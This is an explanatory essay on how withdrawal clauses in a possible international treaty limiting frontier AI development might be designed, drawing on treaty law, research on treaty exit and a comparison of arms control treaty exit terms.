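# Designing withdrawal clauses for an international AI treaty

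## What does a withdrawal clause settle?

A withdrawal clause sets out how a state may lawfully leave a treaty. It specifies the grounds on which the state may withdraw, how much notice it must give and to whom, and which obligations it still has after leaving. The legal scholar Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares drafting such terms to discussing divorce before the wedding. Negotiators still draft them in fields including trade, investment, human rights and arms control.

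Researchers have recently begun to draft treaties that would limit the development of the most capable AI systems, but states have not adopted any of them. Drafters have to decide how a party could withdraw. The law of treaties provides terms for that decision and default rules that apply if the treaty doesn't address withdrawal.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title, so a convention, protocol or accord can qualify. A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A state that has signed a treaty requiring ratification (the formal act of consent, which often follows a vote at home) is not a party until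 it ratifies. Even then, it is not yet a party if the treaty cannot take effect until more states ratify.

Withdrawal is one state's lawful exit from a treaty that continues for the others. It is also called denunciation, especially in older treaties. Termination is the end of a treaty for all its parties. If a treaty has only two parties, the withdrawal of either one terminates it. An AI treaty could easily begin this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a ban on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* presents it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Until a third state joined, either country could end the treaty by leaving.

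A state that suspends a treaty temporarily stops performing some or all of its treaty duties but remains a party. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, the parties concerned need not perform the treaty towards each other during the suspension, but they must avoid acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. In an AI treaty, removing the monitoring equipment from a data centre would plausibly count as such an act.

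The notice period is the time between a state's formal announcement that it is leaving and the day its duties end.

### The parts of a clause

The withdrawal procedure is simple. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) explains that a senior official, usually the foreign minister, sends a brief statement that the state will cease to be a party on a given date. If nobody revokes the statement before then, the withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal clauses differ mostly in the conditions they attach to this statement.

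The *grounds* are the reasons a state must have for leaving. Most clauses require none. Arms control treaties are the main exception, and many of them contain a supreme interests clause, which allows a state to leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state has to give an explanation, but it generally judges for itself whether the events were serious enough. Drafters can also limit when a state may leave without limiting its reasons. Some treaties allow a state to leave at any time, others only after a fixed number of years, at set intervals or when a named event occurs. A state leaves some treaties automatically by ratifying a later one.

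The *notice* period is most often twelve or six months, but when it ends can also depend on events. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the treatment of people in war, withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, but a state that gives notice while involved in a conflict stays bound until peace has been concluded and protected persons have been released and repatriated.

The *addressee* is whoever must receive the announcement. For most multilateral treaties this is the depositary, the government, organisation or official that keeps the original text and handles formal communications about it. Some security treaties also require notice to a political body. A state leaving the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, must send a statement to the United Nations Security Council as well, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how states might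 relax or leave an AI agreement.

The *duties during notice* are all the duties of the treaty, unless the text provides otherwise, and they continue to bind both the departing state and the other parties. Even after it has left, the departing state remains answerable for breaches it committed before or during the notice period. Helfer regards this as a deterrent to opportunistic exit, since a state cannot lawfully announce its departure one day and do what the treaty forbids the next. Drafters may add special obligations for this period. The MIRI draft, for example, requires the departing state to cooperate while the others make sure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

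*Duties afterwards* exist mainly where drafters write them in. A continuing duty is an obligation that still binds a state after its withdrawal takes effect. The best-known examples are in bilateral investment treaties, many of which protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. An investor may have built a factory, for instance, because the treaty promised to protect it.

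Finally, treaties differ in *duration*. A treaty of indefinite duration lasts until the parties end or leave it. A sunset is a date on which the treaty, or some of its limits, ends unless the parties renew it. The withdrawal clause matters less in a treaty with a sunset, because a state that dislikes a treaty with two years left may wait for it to end. Helfer reports that two-thirds of a random sample of 146 treaties had a finite term.

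Exit clauses are common but far from universal. In another sample that Helfer cites, 60 per cent of 142 agreements, most of them bilateral, had one. Almost all of the human rights agreements did, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. An older survey, of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971, put the overall share at nearly 90 per cent, so the figure depends a good deal on the sample. For an AI treaty, the figure for security agreements is the relevant one. Negotiators in that field sometimes leave out an exit clause, by choice or because they cannot agree on one, and what the general law provides then matters.

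### The rules behind the clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting any other states that have agreed to be bound. A state that tries to leave in some other way remains a party and may be in breach if it stops meeting its obligations.

Article 56 covers treaties that contain no provision on termination or withdrawal. A party to such a treaty is presumed to have no right to leave unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. That minimum applies only to these treaties, so if negotiators write a withdrawal clause with a ninety-day notice period, the ninety days apply.

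The wording about the "nature" of a treaty is vague because its drafters disagreed. Helfer compares two views put to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepared the text. In a 1957 report, Gerald Fitzmaurice assumed that a treaty without a withdrawal clause ends only by mutual agreement, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock later tried to sort treaties by subject. He listed trade agreements, military alliances and treaties for technical or scientific cooperation as ones a state could leave, and boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties as ones that continue indefinitely. The Commission was divided over the lists, and the final text contains neither.

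An AI treaty without a withdrawal clause would revive that argument. A limit on a dangerous capability most resembles disarmament, and Waldock's scheme would not let parties withdraw from a disarmament treaty. A government that wanted to leave would point to the provisions on shared testing or safety research and call the treaty technical cooperation. The disarmament reading seems stronger, but the technology could change before the dispute was settled.

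States have a mixed record of following Article 56. In 1997 North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not. The committee reasoned that the omission was deliberate, because an optional protocol to the covenant does provide for withdrawal, and that the rights belong to the people of the country whatever its government does. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result through Article 54, taking the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. Denmark refused. North Korea appears to have accepted the outcome, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report to the committee. The presumption against withdrawal held in this case, but staying in the covenant did not require North Korea to give up a weapon or a technology. Other states have left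 treaties that had no exit clause. The Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states quit the World Health Organization and later came back. The United States left an optional protocol on consular disputes with apparently immediate effect, ignoring the twelve months' notice that Article 56 requires.

Article 56 binds states that have not joined the Vienna Convention only if its rule has become customary international law, meaning law that arises from the general practice of states. Helfer calls it an open question whether the rule has, though he cites one commentator who holds that it has acquired that status since 1969. Clear exit terms in the AI treaty would avoid most of this uncertainty.

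A state may withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the text or the other parties allow something narrower (Article 44), so a government that objects to inspections but accepts a limit on training would have to leave both or stay in both. By default, a state may also revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect (Article 68). In October 2016, South Africa announced that it would leave the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court, with effect a year later, but it revoked its notice after a South African court held the notice unconstitutional in February 2017. A notice period therefore gives the departing state time to reconsider and the other parties time to prepare.

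Under Article 70, a state has no further obligation to perform the treaty from the date its withdrawal takes effect. Rights, obligations and legal situations that performance of the treaty had already created survive. Under Article 43, so do any duties the state would owe under international law anyway. These rules would preserve a debt or a claim for an earlier breach, but a former party would not have to keep its chips under inspection or refrain from training a system that the treaty had forbidden.

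Article 62 of the convention also lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for withdrawal, but only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed the obligations still to be performed.

### What an AI treaty would limit

Proposals for limiting AI usually begin with training, the computation that produces a model. A compute cap limits the computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Finke treats such a cap as the main restriction. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². It cites an estimate that, as of 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed cap. A cap that low would require the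 leading countries to give up training runs they already know how to do.

A cap on compute alone would not stop AI progress, as Finke acknowledges, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. The MIRI draft would therefore also require parties to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth very roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would have to restrict some research too, including work on training methods that would sharply reduce the computing power needed for a given capability.

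In a breakout, a state leaves or defies a treaty and then quickly and openly builds a capability the treaty forbids. Breakout time is how long the state needs to build that capability, starting from the assets it already has. Reaction time is how long the remaining parties need to decide on a response and carry it out.

The central problem for a withdrawal clause is how these times compare with the notice period. Notice is supposed to give the remaining parties time to respond. But a state leaving an AI treaty may already have the chips, engineers and code, so its breakout time could be a few months, about as long as many notice periods. If it prepares during the notice period, it may need even less time once its duties end, and the other parties may not have agreed on a response by then. A longer notice period, however, can give a party a reason to break the treaty instead of leaving it,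 if a rival outside the treaty is catching up and the party must wait a year before it can lawfully respond. And a state can stop complying on the day it gives notice, or without giving notice, unless the treaty gives the other parties some physical control over its chips.

### What binds states today

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may build. The closest thing to a binding agreement on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China.

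The convention was still not in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed only one, the European Union's of 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention needed four more, at least three of them from Council members. The EU had consented to be bound but was not yet a party.

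After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described talks on AI risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). For the incident channel to function, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other, according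 to Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding would be a treaty under the Vienna Convention only if the two governments put it in writing and intended international law to govern it. The reported terms of the dialogue don't restrict training, chips or research, so neither government has yet taken on the kind of obligation an AI withdrawal clause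 would govern.

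## Why let states leave an AI treaty at all?

If the United States or China left an AI treaty, restraint by the remaining parties might achieve little, because a single developer could create the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. Drafters might therefore prefer to give no party a right to leave. The usual argument against this is that fewer states would join or they would promise less, and a state that regretted joining might cheat.

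### Insurance and its price

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government signing a treaty doesn't know how burdensome compliance will be in ten years, or whether the benefits it expects will appear. Signing is less risky if it can leave should the treaty turn out badly. Helfer therefore expects exit clauses to lead more states to ratify, and to let negotiators agree on deeper commitments than states would otherwise accept.

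*I am leaving EU* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) models this idea mathematically for currency unions and federations. A member's net benefit at any moment is θ + x, where θ is the benefit it expects at the outset and x is a random term that starts at zero and changes with circumstances. Since x is as likely to rise as to fall, a member that can never leave values the agreement at θ/r, where r is the rate at which it discounts future benefits, so it joins only if θ is positive. A right to leave lets a member withdraw if x falls so far that membership becomes a lasting burden. This makes the agreement worth more than θ/r, so a state whose θ is slightly negative might still join.

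The right to leave is also worth more when x fluctuates more. In an AI treaty, x would probably fluctuate a lot, since governments could revise their view of the technology's dangers and benefits several times within a few years. They would therefore value an exit right highly when deciding whether to join, but would also be more likely to use it.

The right to leave insures each state against a bad treaty, but it creates risks for the other parties. Helfer worries that a state will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that partners who foresee this will put less into the treaty themselves. An AI treaty might require a government to move its chips into monitored facilities and let its best research teams disperse. It would hesitate to do either if its rival could lawfully resume training within a year.

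States can also use the threat of leaving to bargain. The United States quit UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, in 1984 and returned in 2003, after UNESCO had addressed American complaints. A leading AI power would have even more leverage over a treaty body, since the treaty would be worth little without that country.

Negotiators therefore have to make leaving neither too easy nor too hard. Helfer argues that if the conditions are too light, states will leave for selfish reasons and cooperation will break down. Conditions that are too heavy may lead states to refuse to sign, or many may sign and then violate the treaty when compliance becomes more burdensome. Strict terms also discourage states that never seriously meant to comply, while lenient terms let out members that would otherwise become habitual violators. Helfer doubts that negotiators can calibrate any of this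 precisely.

### Why clauses vary

The right balance depends partly on why states need the treaty. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 86 international agreements and found that long notice periods were more common where there was an enforcement problem, according to a summary in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). An enforcement problem exists when members have an incentive to break the agreement. In arms control, for example, each side would like to keep its own weapons while the other disarms.

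Long notice periods suit these agreements because a defecting state gains most while the others are still complying. If a state has to announce its departure and keep complying for a year, the others can use that year to prepare, and they can stop restraining themselves when it does. Leaving then brings a smaller advantage, and staying is less risky. This assumes that the departing state actually complies during the notice period.

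Koremenos's later work distinguishes enforcement problems from commitment problems, in which a government wants to tie itself or its successors to a policy they may later be tempted to abandon. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports her finding that treaties dealing with commitment problems more often have long initial waiting periods, during which no party may give notice of withdrawal. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a party had to wait three years before it could give a year's notice.

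An AI treaty would face both problems. The United States and China would each be tempted to train above the cap while the other complied, and each would have to worry about what its own next leaders might do. On this reasoning, the treaty should have a waiting period followed by a long notice period. But the 86 agreements show only what negotiators tended to write, not that long notice kept anyone from defecting. Uncertainty about AI also gives states a reason to want a quicker way out.

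### Do exit terms attract members?

Peacock and colleagues tested part of the insurance argument with data on which states signed 619 environmental agreements between 2004 and 2014. Their network model treats each signature as a link between a state and an agreement, and lets earlier links affect later ones. Agreements that required more than twelve months' notice of withdrawal had roughly ten times the odds of gaining another signature as those that required exactly twelve, or 7.6 times in a second version of the model. In the main model, agreements with shorter notice had only about a sixth of the odds of the twelve-month agreements, and those with no stated notice period had a little over half.

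This result only partly supports the idea of exit as insurance. States were less likely to sign agreements with no stated notice period, which often means no exit clause, but they were even less likely to sign agreements that members could leave quickly. They may have cared more about being able to rely on other members than about their own freedom to leave.

The finding on long notice is fragile, however. Only about 2 per cent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, had notice periods above twelve months. In data from 1994 to 2004, long notice was associated with fewer signatures. Peacock and colleagues take this to mean that the effect changed over time, but with so few treaties, the difference could just as well reflect which agreements happened to be open for signature in each decade.

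They also found that states prefer familiar clauses. For example, a state's odds of signing were about twice as high if it had already joined four agreements with the same notice period rather than one. They attribute this to treaty advisers, who tend to favour terms they have approved before. They expect such habits to matter less when the stakes are high, so an AI treaty probably wouldn't gain much from a standard clause.

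Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans give more support to the insurance argument in *Insuring the weak*. Using regression analysis of international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, they found that exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where decisions need unanimity. They argue that a state without a veto fears being outvoted later and asks for an exit right as protection.

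In their model, a dominant group can adopt a policy that benefits it by x and harms the weaker members by the same amount. Weaker members who initially gain θ from membership are left with θ − x. Without a veto or a right to leave, they have no protection against a very large x. If they can leave freely, they will do so once x exceeds θ, so the dominant group has a reason to stop before that point. Daßler and colleagues point out that in this situation the exit right works without anyone using it or even threatening to. A low number of withdrawals therefore doesn't prove that a clause has no effect.

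The same concern could arise if an AI treaty let its treaty body lower the compute cap by majority vote. Smaller members would then have good reason to ask for an exit right. The case for that right would be weaker if every member could veto a change.

Neither study shows what would happen if drafters added an exit clause to a treaty or removed one. Negotiators choose the clause with the likely members in mind, and they may demand long notice because they already expect broad support. Peacock and colleagues partly addressed this by rerunning their analysis on states that joined only after an agreement had taken effect. The results held up, but those states also chose which agreements to join. In the study of organisations, founders bargained over voting rules and exit rights together, so one may not have caused the other. The sample also includes only organisations that states succeeded in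 founding, so it omits any talks that collapsed because a government could not get an exit right.

### What does leaving cost a state?

An exit right does less damage to a treaty if states that use it face consequences. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured one such consequence, the effect of a withdrawal on later cooperation with the state that left. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010. Schmidt concentrated on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that continued for the others, to avoid confusing one departure with those that followed it.

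For each case, Schmidt compared the treaty's members with similar states outside it, before and after the announcement. Schmidt matched the states on trade, national power, level of democracy and past cooperation with the departing state, and counted how many treaties each went on to join that the departing state already belonged to. Over seven years, the treaty's members joined 7.9 per cent fewer of these than the matched outsiders did. For an average treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of an expected 368.

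Outsiders also knew about the withdrawal but did not change their behaviour. If leaving gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, they should have become more reluctant too. Schmidt concludes that withdrawal mainly harms relations with the states that experienced it directly. The two groups had followed similar trends before the withdrawal, so it is less likely that relations were already deteriorating and the withdrawal was only a symptom.

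This looks like a weak deterrent for an AI treaty. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would hardly give it up to avoid losing 29 ratifications spread over seven years. The average may understate the damage, though. Schmidt found that it spread to other fields after withdrawals from economic and security treaties, but not after withdrawals from environmental or human rights treaties. Only nine of the 222 cases involved security treaties, which is too few to say much about arms control.

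Selection also affects these results. States tend to leave when they expect to lose little by it, so those that stayed may have had more to lose. The UN's records also cover lawful withdrawals better than cases in which a state stopped complying without withdrawing, so Schmidt could not compare the consequences of leaving with those of cheating. The study did not cover bilateral treaties, and an AI treaty might begin as one.

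A departure can also weaken the organisation left behind. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals in general do not end international organisations, but that the departure of a founding member can hasten an organisation's end. When economically powerful states left, organisations seemed more likely to survive, often because they reformed or the state came back. The United States and China would probably be both founders and the most powerful members of an AI treaty, so the findings conflict on whether losing either would make the treaty more or less likely to survive.

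### Can drafters simply leave the clause out?

Helfer wrote in 2019 that he knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal. The 1934 treaty between the United States and Cuba comes close, because it keeps the lease of Guantánamo Bay in effect until both governments agree to change it or the United States abandons the naval station. Drafters who want to prevent withdrawal usually don't mention it in the treaty and rely on the presumption against withdrawal in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention.

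The UN Charter is the best-known example of a treaty with no express withdrawal clause. It lacks one partly because of what happened at the League of Nations, which allowed members to withdraw. Germany, Italy, Japan and several others left the League in the decade before the Second World War, which spared them even the mild sanctions it tried to impose. Despite the Charter's lack of a withdrawal clause, Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the UN. It later resumed its seat and accepted the UN's view that it had only stopped participating for a time.

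North Korea, too, remained in the civil and political rights covenant after its failed attempt to leave in 1997. Some scholars regard such outcomes as evidence that customary law forbids withdrawal from treaties that lack an exit clause. Helfer concludes instead that states leave when the pressure is great enough, so prohibiting withdrawal may not be the best way to preserve cooperation. UNESCO's members seem to have reached a similar conclusion, as they amended its constitution to permit withdrawal after Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland walked out in the 1950s.

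In these cases the absent state could return without having done much irreversible harm. Indonesia, for example, could take back its seat. A state that had spent a similar absence training a forbidden AI system could also rejoin the treaty, but it would still know how to build the system.

Scholars of federalism have had a similar debate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others argue that constitutions should not allow regions to secede, because a ban commits everyone to a union that benefits them all. Huysmans and Crombez reply that a ban does not stop a determined member and may leave war as its only way out. They favour a right to leave that carries a penalty. Their example is the Latin Monetary Union, whose members agreed in 1885 that a departing country must buy back its silver from the others' banks at a loss. No member left until 1926. The comparison is imperfect because a party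 to an AI treaty might break it in secret, which a seceding region cannot do.

### Finke's case for omitting it

Finke recommends a withdrawal clause for an AI agreement, largely because a state outside it might be able to build frontier AI. The parties would then need a lawful way to resume development before the outsider overtook them. If no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so, Finke would leave the clause out.

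There is a good argument against letting states leave a treaty that includes every capable state. No member could claim that it had to leave to keep up with a non-member. Any state that left would gain an advantage over those still complying, so a withdrawal clause meant to protect states from a bad bargain would be hard to distinguish from permission to race.

Finke's historical support is weaker. It consists of the controversy over withdrawals from two nuclear arms treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But after an initial term, any party could end the naval treaty by giving notice, without stating a reason, as Japan did. According to Finke, several parties had by then violated the treaty, at least in spirit. The naval treaty's history is better evidence for delaying the right to leave than for denying it, and it suggests that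 states with no immediate exit may cheat.

A state might also want to leave for reasons unrelated to outsiders. It might suspect another party of cheating but lack the proof it would need to suspend the treaty lawfully. Or it might conclude that safe development had become possible while the other parties refused to raise the cap. Finke's proposal partly addresses this problem by letting the agreement lapse after five years unless the parties agree on how to continue. Five years could still be a long wait for a government that believed it was falling behind.

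If such a state had no right to leave, it could comply unwillingly, defy the treaty openly or violate it in secret. Finke accepts that violations become more likely when an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty, and adds that an agreement reaches this point early if the parties cannot physically stop each other's AI development. Helfer, writing about treaties in general, asks why a government would ever announce that it was leaving if it could cheat with little risk of being caught.

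The value of a right to leave depends on how well the parties can detect violations. If detection is poor, a state that wants a forbidden system will probably cheat whether or not it may leave, since giving notice would only alert its rivals. If detection is very good, a state with no right to leave can't hide a violation, so it must either comply or openly defy the treaty. The right matters most between these extremes, where a state considers secret work risky but would still prefer it to staying behind. Being allowed to leave might persuade that state to announce its plans, giving the others a warning they would otherwise miss.

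Some violations of an AI treaty would probably be easier to detect than others. A large data centre is hard to conceal because it needs a building and a great deal of electricity. Research on more efficient training methods needs far less and could continue in an ordinary office. Omitting a withdrawal clause would therefore be safe only if, in addition to Finke's condition, monitoring were good enough to stop an unwilling member from doing such research unnoticed.

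### Would anyone want to leave?

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, doubts that leaving would be very attractive. In an online discussion of the draft, he argued that states would adopt such a treaty only if at least some of their leaders were seriously worried about superintelligence, and that members would then try to keep AI infrastructure from non-members. A state that joined could receive chips to run existing AI models. A state that stayed out would either go without chips or risk having members disrupt its AI projects, and a state that withdrew would be in the same position.

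Scher attributed this result mainly to the circumstances and to leaders' awareness of the risk, and did not claim that the draft's wording would produce it. He also said he had little confidence in the draft's particular withdrawal terms. He expected states to negotiate them heavily, and said he and his co-authors had no special expertise in them.

His argument fits Helfer's account, in which the remaining parties can punish a departing state by cutting it off from a treaty's benefits only if they can withhold those benefits. A former member would still benefit from a safer world, but the remaining parties may be able to stop selling it chips. For a country that imports all its advanced processors, losing that supply could matter much more than the diplomatic consequences Schmidt measured. Access to chips could also be a reason to join, which would make an exit right less necessary as an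 inducement.

The incentive to stay is weakest for the United States and China, the two states whose departure would matter most. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and China makes some of its own. Either state could also keep using the chips it already had, unless the treaty placed them under someone else's control. Scher's argument also depends on leaders remaining worried. A government would be most likely to consider leaving after it had decided that the danger was exaggerated, and if other governments agreed, they would have less reason to refuse it chips.

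## What exit terms have existing treaties used?

Drafters who decide to let states leave an AI treaty can draw on about a century of arms control. The table below compares fifteen treaties that limit weapons or military activity, with the Paris Agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention included for contrast. The terms are the original ones, and several of the treaties have since ended. "Supreme interests" in the grounds column means the treaty has a supreme interests clause.

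| Treaty, subject and exit article | Duration | Grounds | Notice | Addressee | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 (warships), Art. XXIII | To 31 December 1936, then until two years after any party's notice | None | 2 years | US government, which informs the others | One party's notice ends the treaty for all; conference within a year of notice |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 (nuclear tests above ground and under water), Art. IV | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 3 months | All other parties | No duty to state the events |
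| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 (includes a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit), Art. XVI | No end date | None | 1 year | Depositary governments | No notice in the treaty's first year |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 (spread of nuclear weapons), Art. X | 25 years; extended indefinitely in 1995 | Supreme interests | 3 months | All other parties; Security Council | Statement of events |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972, Art. XIII | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 3 months | All other parties; Security Council | Statement of events |
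| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 (missile defences), Art. XV | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 6 months | The other party | Statement of events |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 (ground-launched missiles), Art. XV | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 6 months | The other party | Statement of events |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 (tanks, artillery, aircraft), Art. XIX | Unlimited | Supreme interests, or another party's build-up of arms outside the limits | 150 days | Depositary; all other parties | Statement of events; conference within 21 days |
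| START I, 1991 (long-range nuclear forces), Art. XVII | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | Supreme interests | 6 months | The other party | Statement of events |
| Open Skies, 1992 (observation flights), Art. XV | Unlimited | None | 6 months | A depositary; all other parties | Conference 30 to 60 days after notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993, Art. XVI | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 90 days | All other parties; Executive Council; depositary; Security Council | Statement of events |
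| Comprehensive Test Ban (CTBT), 1996 (all nuclear tests; not in force), Art. IX | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 6 months | All other parties; Executive Council; depositary; Security Council | Statement of events |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 (landmines), Art. 20 | Unlimited | None, but full explanation required | 6 months | All other parties; depositary; Security Council | No exit during an armed conflict |
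| New START, 2010 (long-range nuclear forces), Art. XIV | 10 years, extendable by up to five | Supreme interests | 3 months | The other party | Statement of events |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty, 2017, Art. 17 | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 12 months | Depositary | Statement of events; no exit during an armed conflict |
| *Paris Agreement*, 2015 (climate), Art. 28 | No end date | None | 1 year | Depositary | No notice in a party's first three years |
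| *Council of Europe AI convention*, 2024, Art. 35 | No end date | None | 3 months, rounded up to the start of a month | Secretary General of the Council | None |

Secondary accounts of these terms are not always reliable. The appendix to Finke's paper lists the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) quote the article in full in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, as do Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped to negotiate the treaty. Finke also says Japan gave notice under the naval treaty after 24 years, but that treaty lasted less than fifteen years from signature. Time reported Japan's notice when it happened, two years before the treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

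### How much notice do states give?

Twelve of the fifteen weapons treaties let a state leave within six months of giving notice. Five require three months or 90 days, six require six months, and the CFE treaty falls in between. The Outer Space Treaty and the nuclear prohibition treaty require a year, and the naval treaty requires two years.

Notice periods for withdrawal have not become steadily longer or shorter over time. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, requires three months' notice, while the ABM Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union that May, required six. START I also required six months, but its eventual successor, New START, required three.

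The wording of exit clauses varies much less than the numbers in them. Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, contains the Limited Test Ban's exit clause as the House of Commons heard it that July. Later treaties repeated its language about extraordinary events and supreme interests almost word for word, but added procedural requirements. The NPT requires the departing state to describe the events and notify the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires it to notify the Executive Council, part of the convention's own treaty body (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

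According to an analysis of the CTBT published by the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty's exit terms are similar to those of the INF Treaty, START, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT. But the INF Treaty and START required six months' notice, while the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT require about three. Negotiators evidently copied the clause but set the notice period separately for each treaty.

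The treaties do not explain the length of their notice periods, but one clue is how governments expected to use the withdrawal clause. In August 1995, during the CTBT negotiations, President Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw from such a treaty, in consultation with Congress, if his defence and energy secretaries told him that they could no longer certify high confidence in a type of nuclear weapon critical to deterrence. Ageing warheads usually deteriorate gradually, and a test takes time to prepare, so a six-month wait would have done the United States little harm in that case. However, Clinton was explaining why he wanted the right to withdraw, and did not comment on the notice period.

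Finke proposes a four-month period because the clause is meant for the case of an outsider catching up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about that long.

### How common is a short notice period?

Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, which would mean that about 24 of them had notice periods of roughly four months or less. The 86 are probably the agreements with an exit clause in the random sample of 142 that Helfer cites, since 60 per cent of 142 is about 85. The low rank of four months also fits Helfer's report that twelve and six months are the most common periods. But the percentile is Finke's figure, and the appendix contains mistakes, so it is safer to treat it as approximate.

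Four months would rank above five and below ten of the fifteen weapons treaties in the table, much the same place as in the random sample. But most agreements in the random sample are bilateral, and many have nothing to do with security, while the table lists prominent treaties, several between nuclear powers. The table is therefore a better guide than the sample to what the United States and China might accept, but a poor guide to treaties in general.

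*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that, in a later version of the sample, 70 per cent of agreements have withdrawal provisions and 19 per cent have escape clauses, which let a state set aside some duties for a time without leaving. Only 13 agreements, around 6 per cent, have no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date, so an AI treaty with none of these would be unusual. Koremenos argues that details such as the notice period keep states from using their flexibility in ways that would undermine cooperation.

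### Why do weapons treaties allow such quick exits?

Most of the weapons treaties in the table require less notice than the Paris Agreement, although Koremenos and Nau's finding on enforcement problems suggests that arms control treaties would require long notice. Fifteen hand-picked treaties cannot refute a finding from a random sample, but they are the closest precedents for an AI treaty, so it matters why their notice periods are short.

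Negotiators may have accepted shorter notice in exchange for stricter grounds. All five weapons treaties with notice of three months or 90 days have a supreme interests clause, while the four that set no grounds require at least six months. Longer notice is reasonable when a government may leave for any reason, but hard to demand of one that must claim an emergency. The nuclear prohibition treaty is an exception, requiring both a supreme interests claim and a year's notice. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so its drafters did not have to satisfy a government that relied on such weapons.

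This exchange makes sense only if the required grounds restrain states from withdrawing. Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* concludes that having to give an explanation moderated neither the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty nor North Korea's from the NPT. If that is generally true, the treaties with three-month notice periods are easy to leave.

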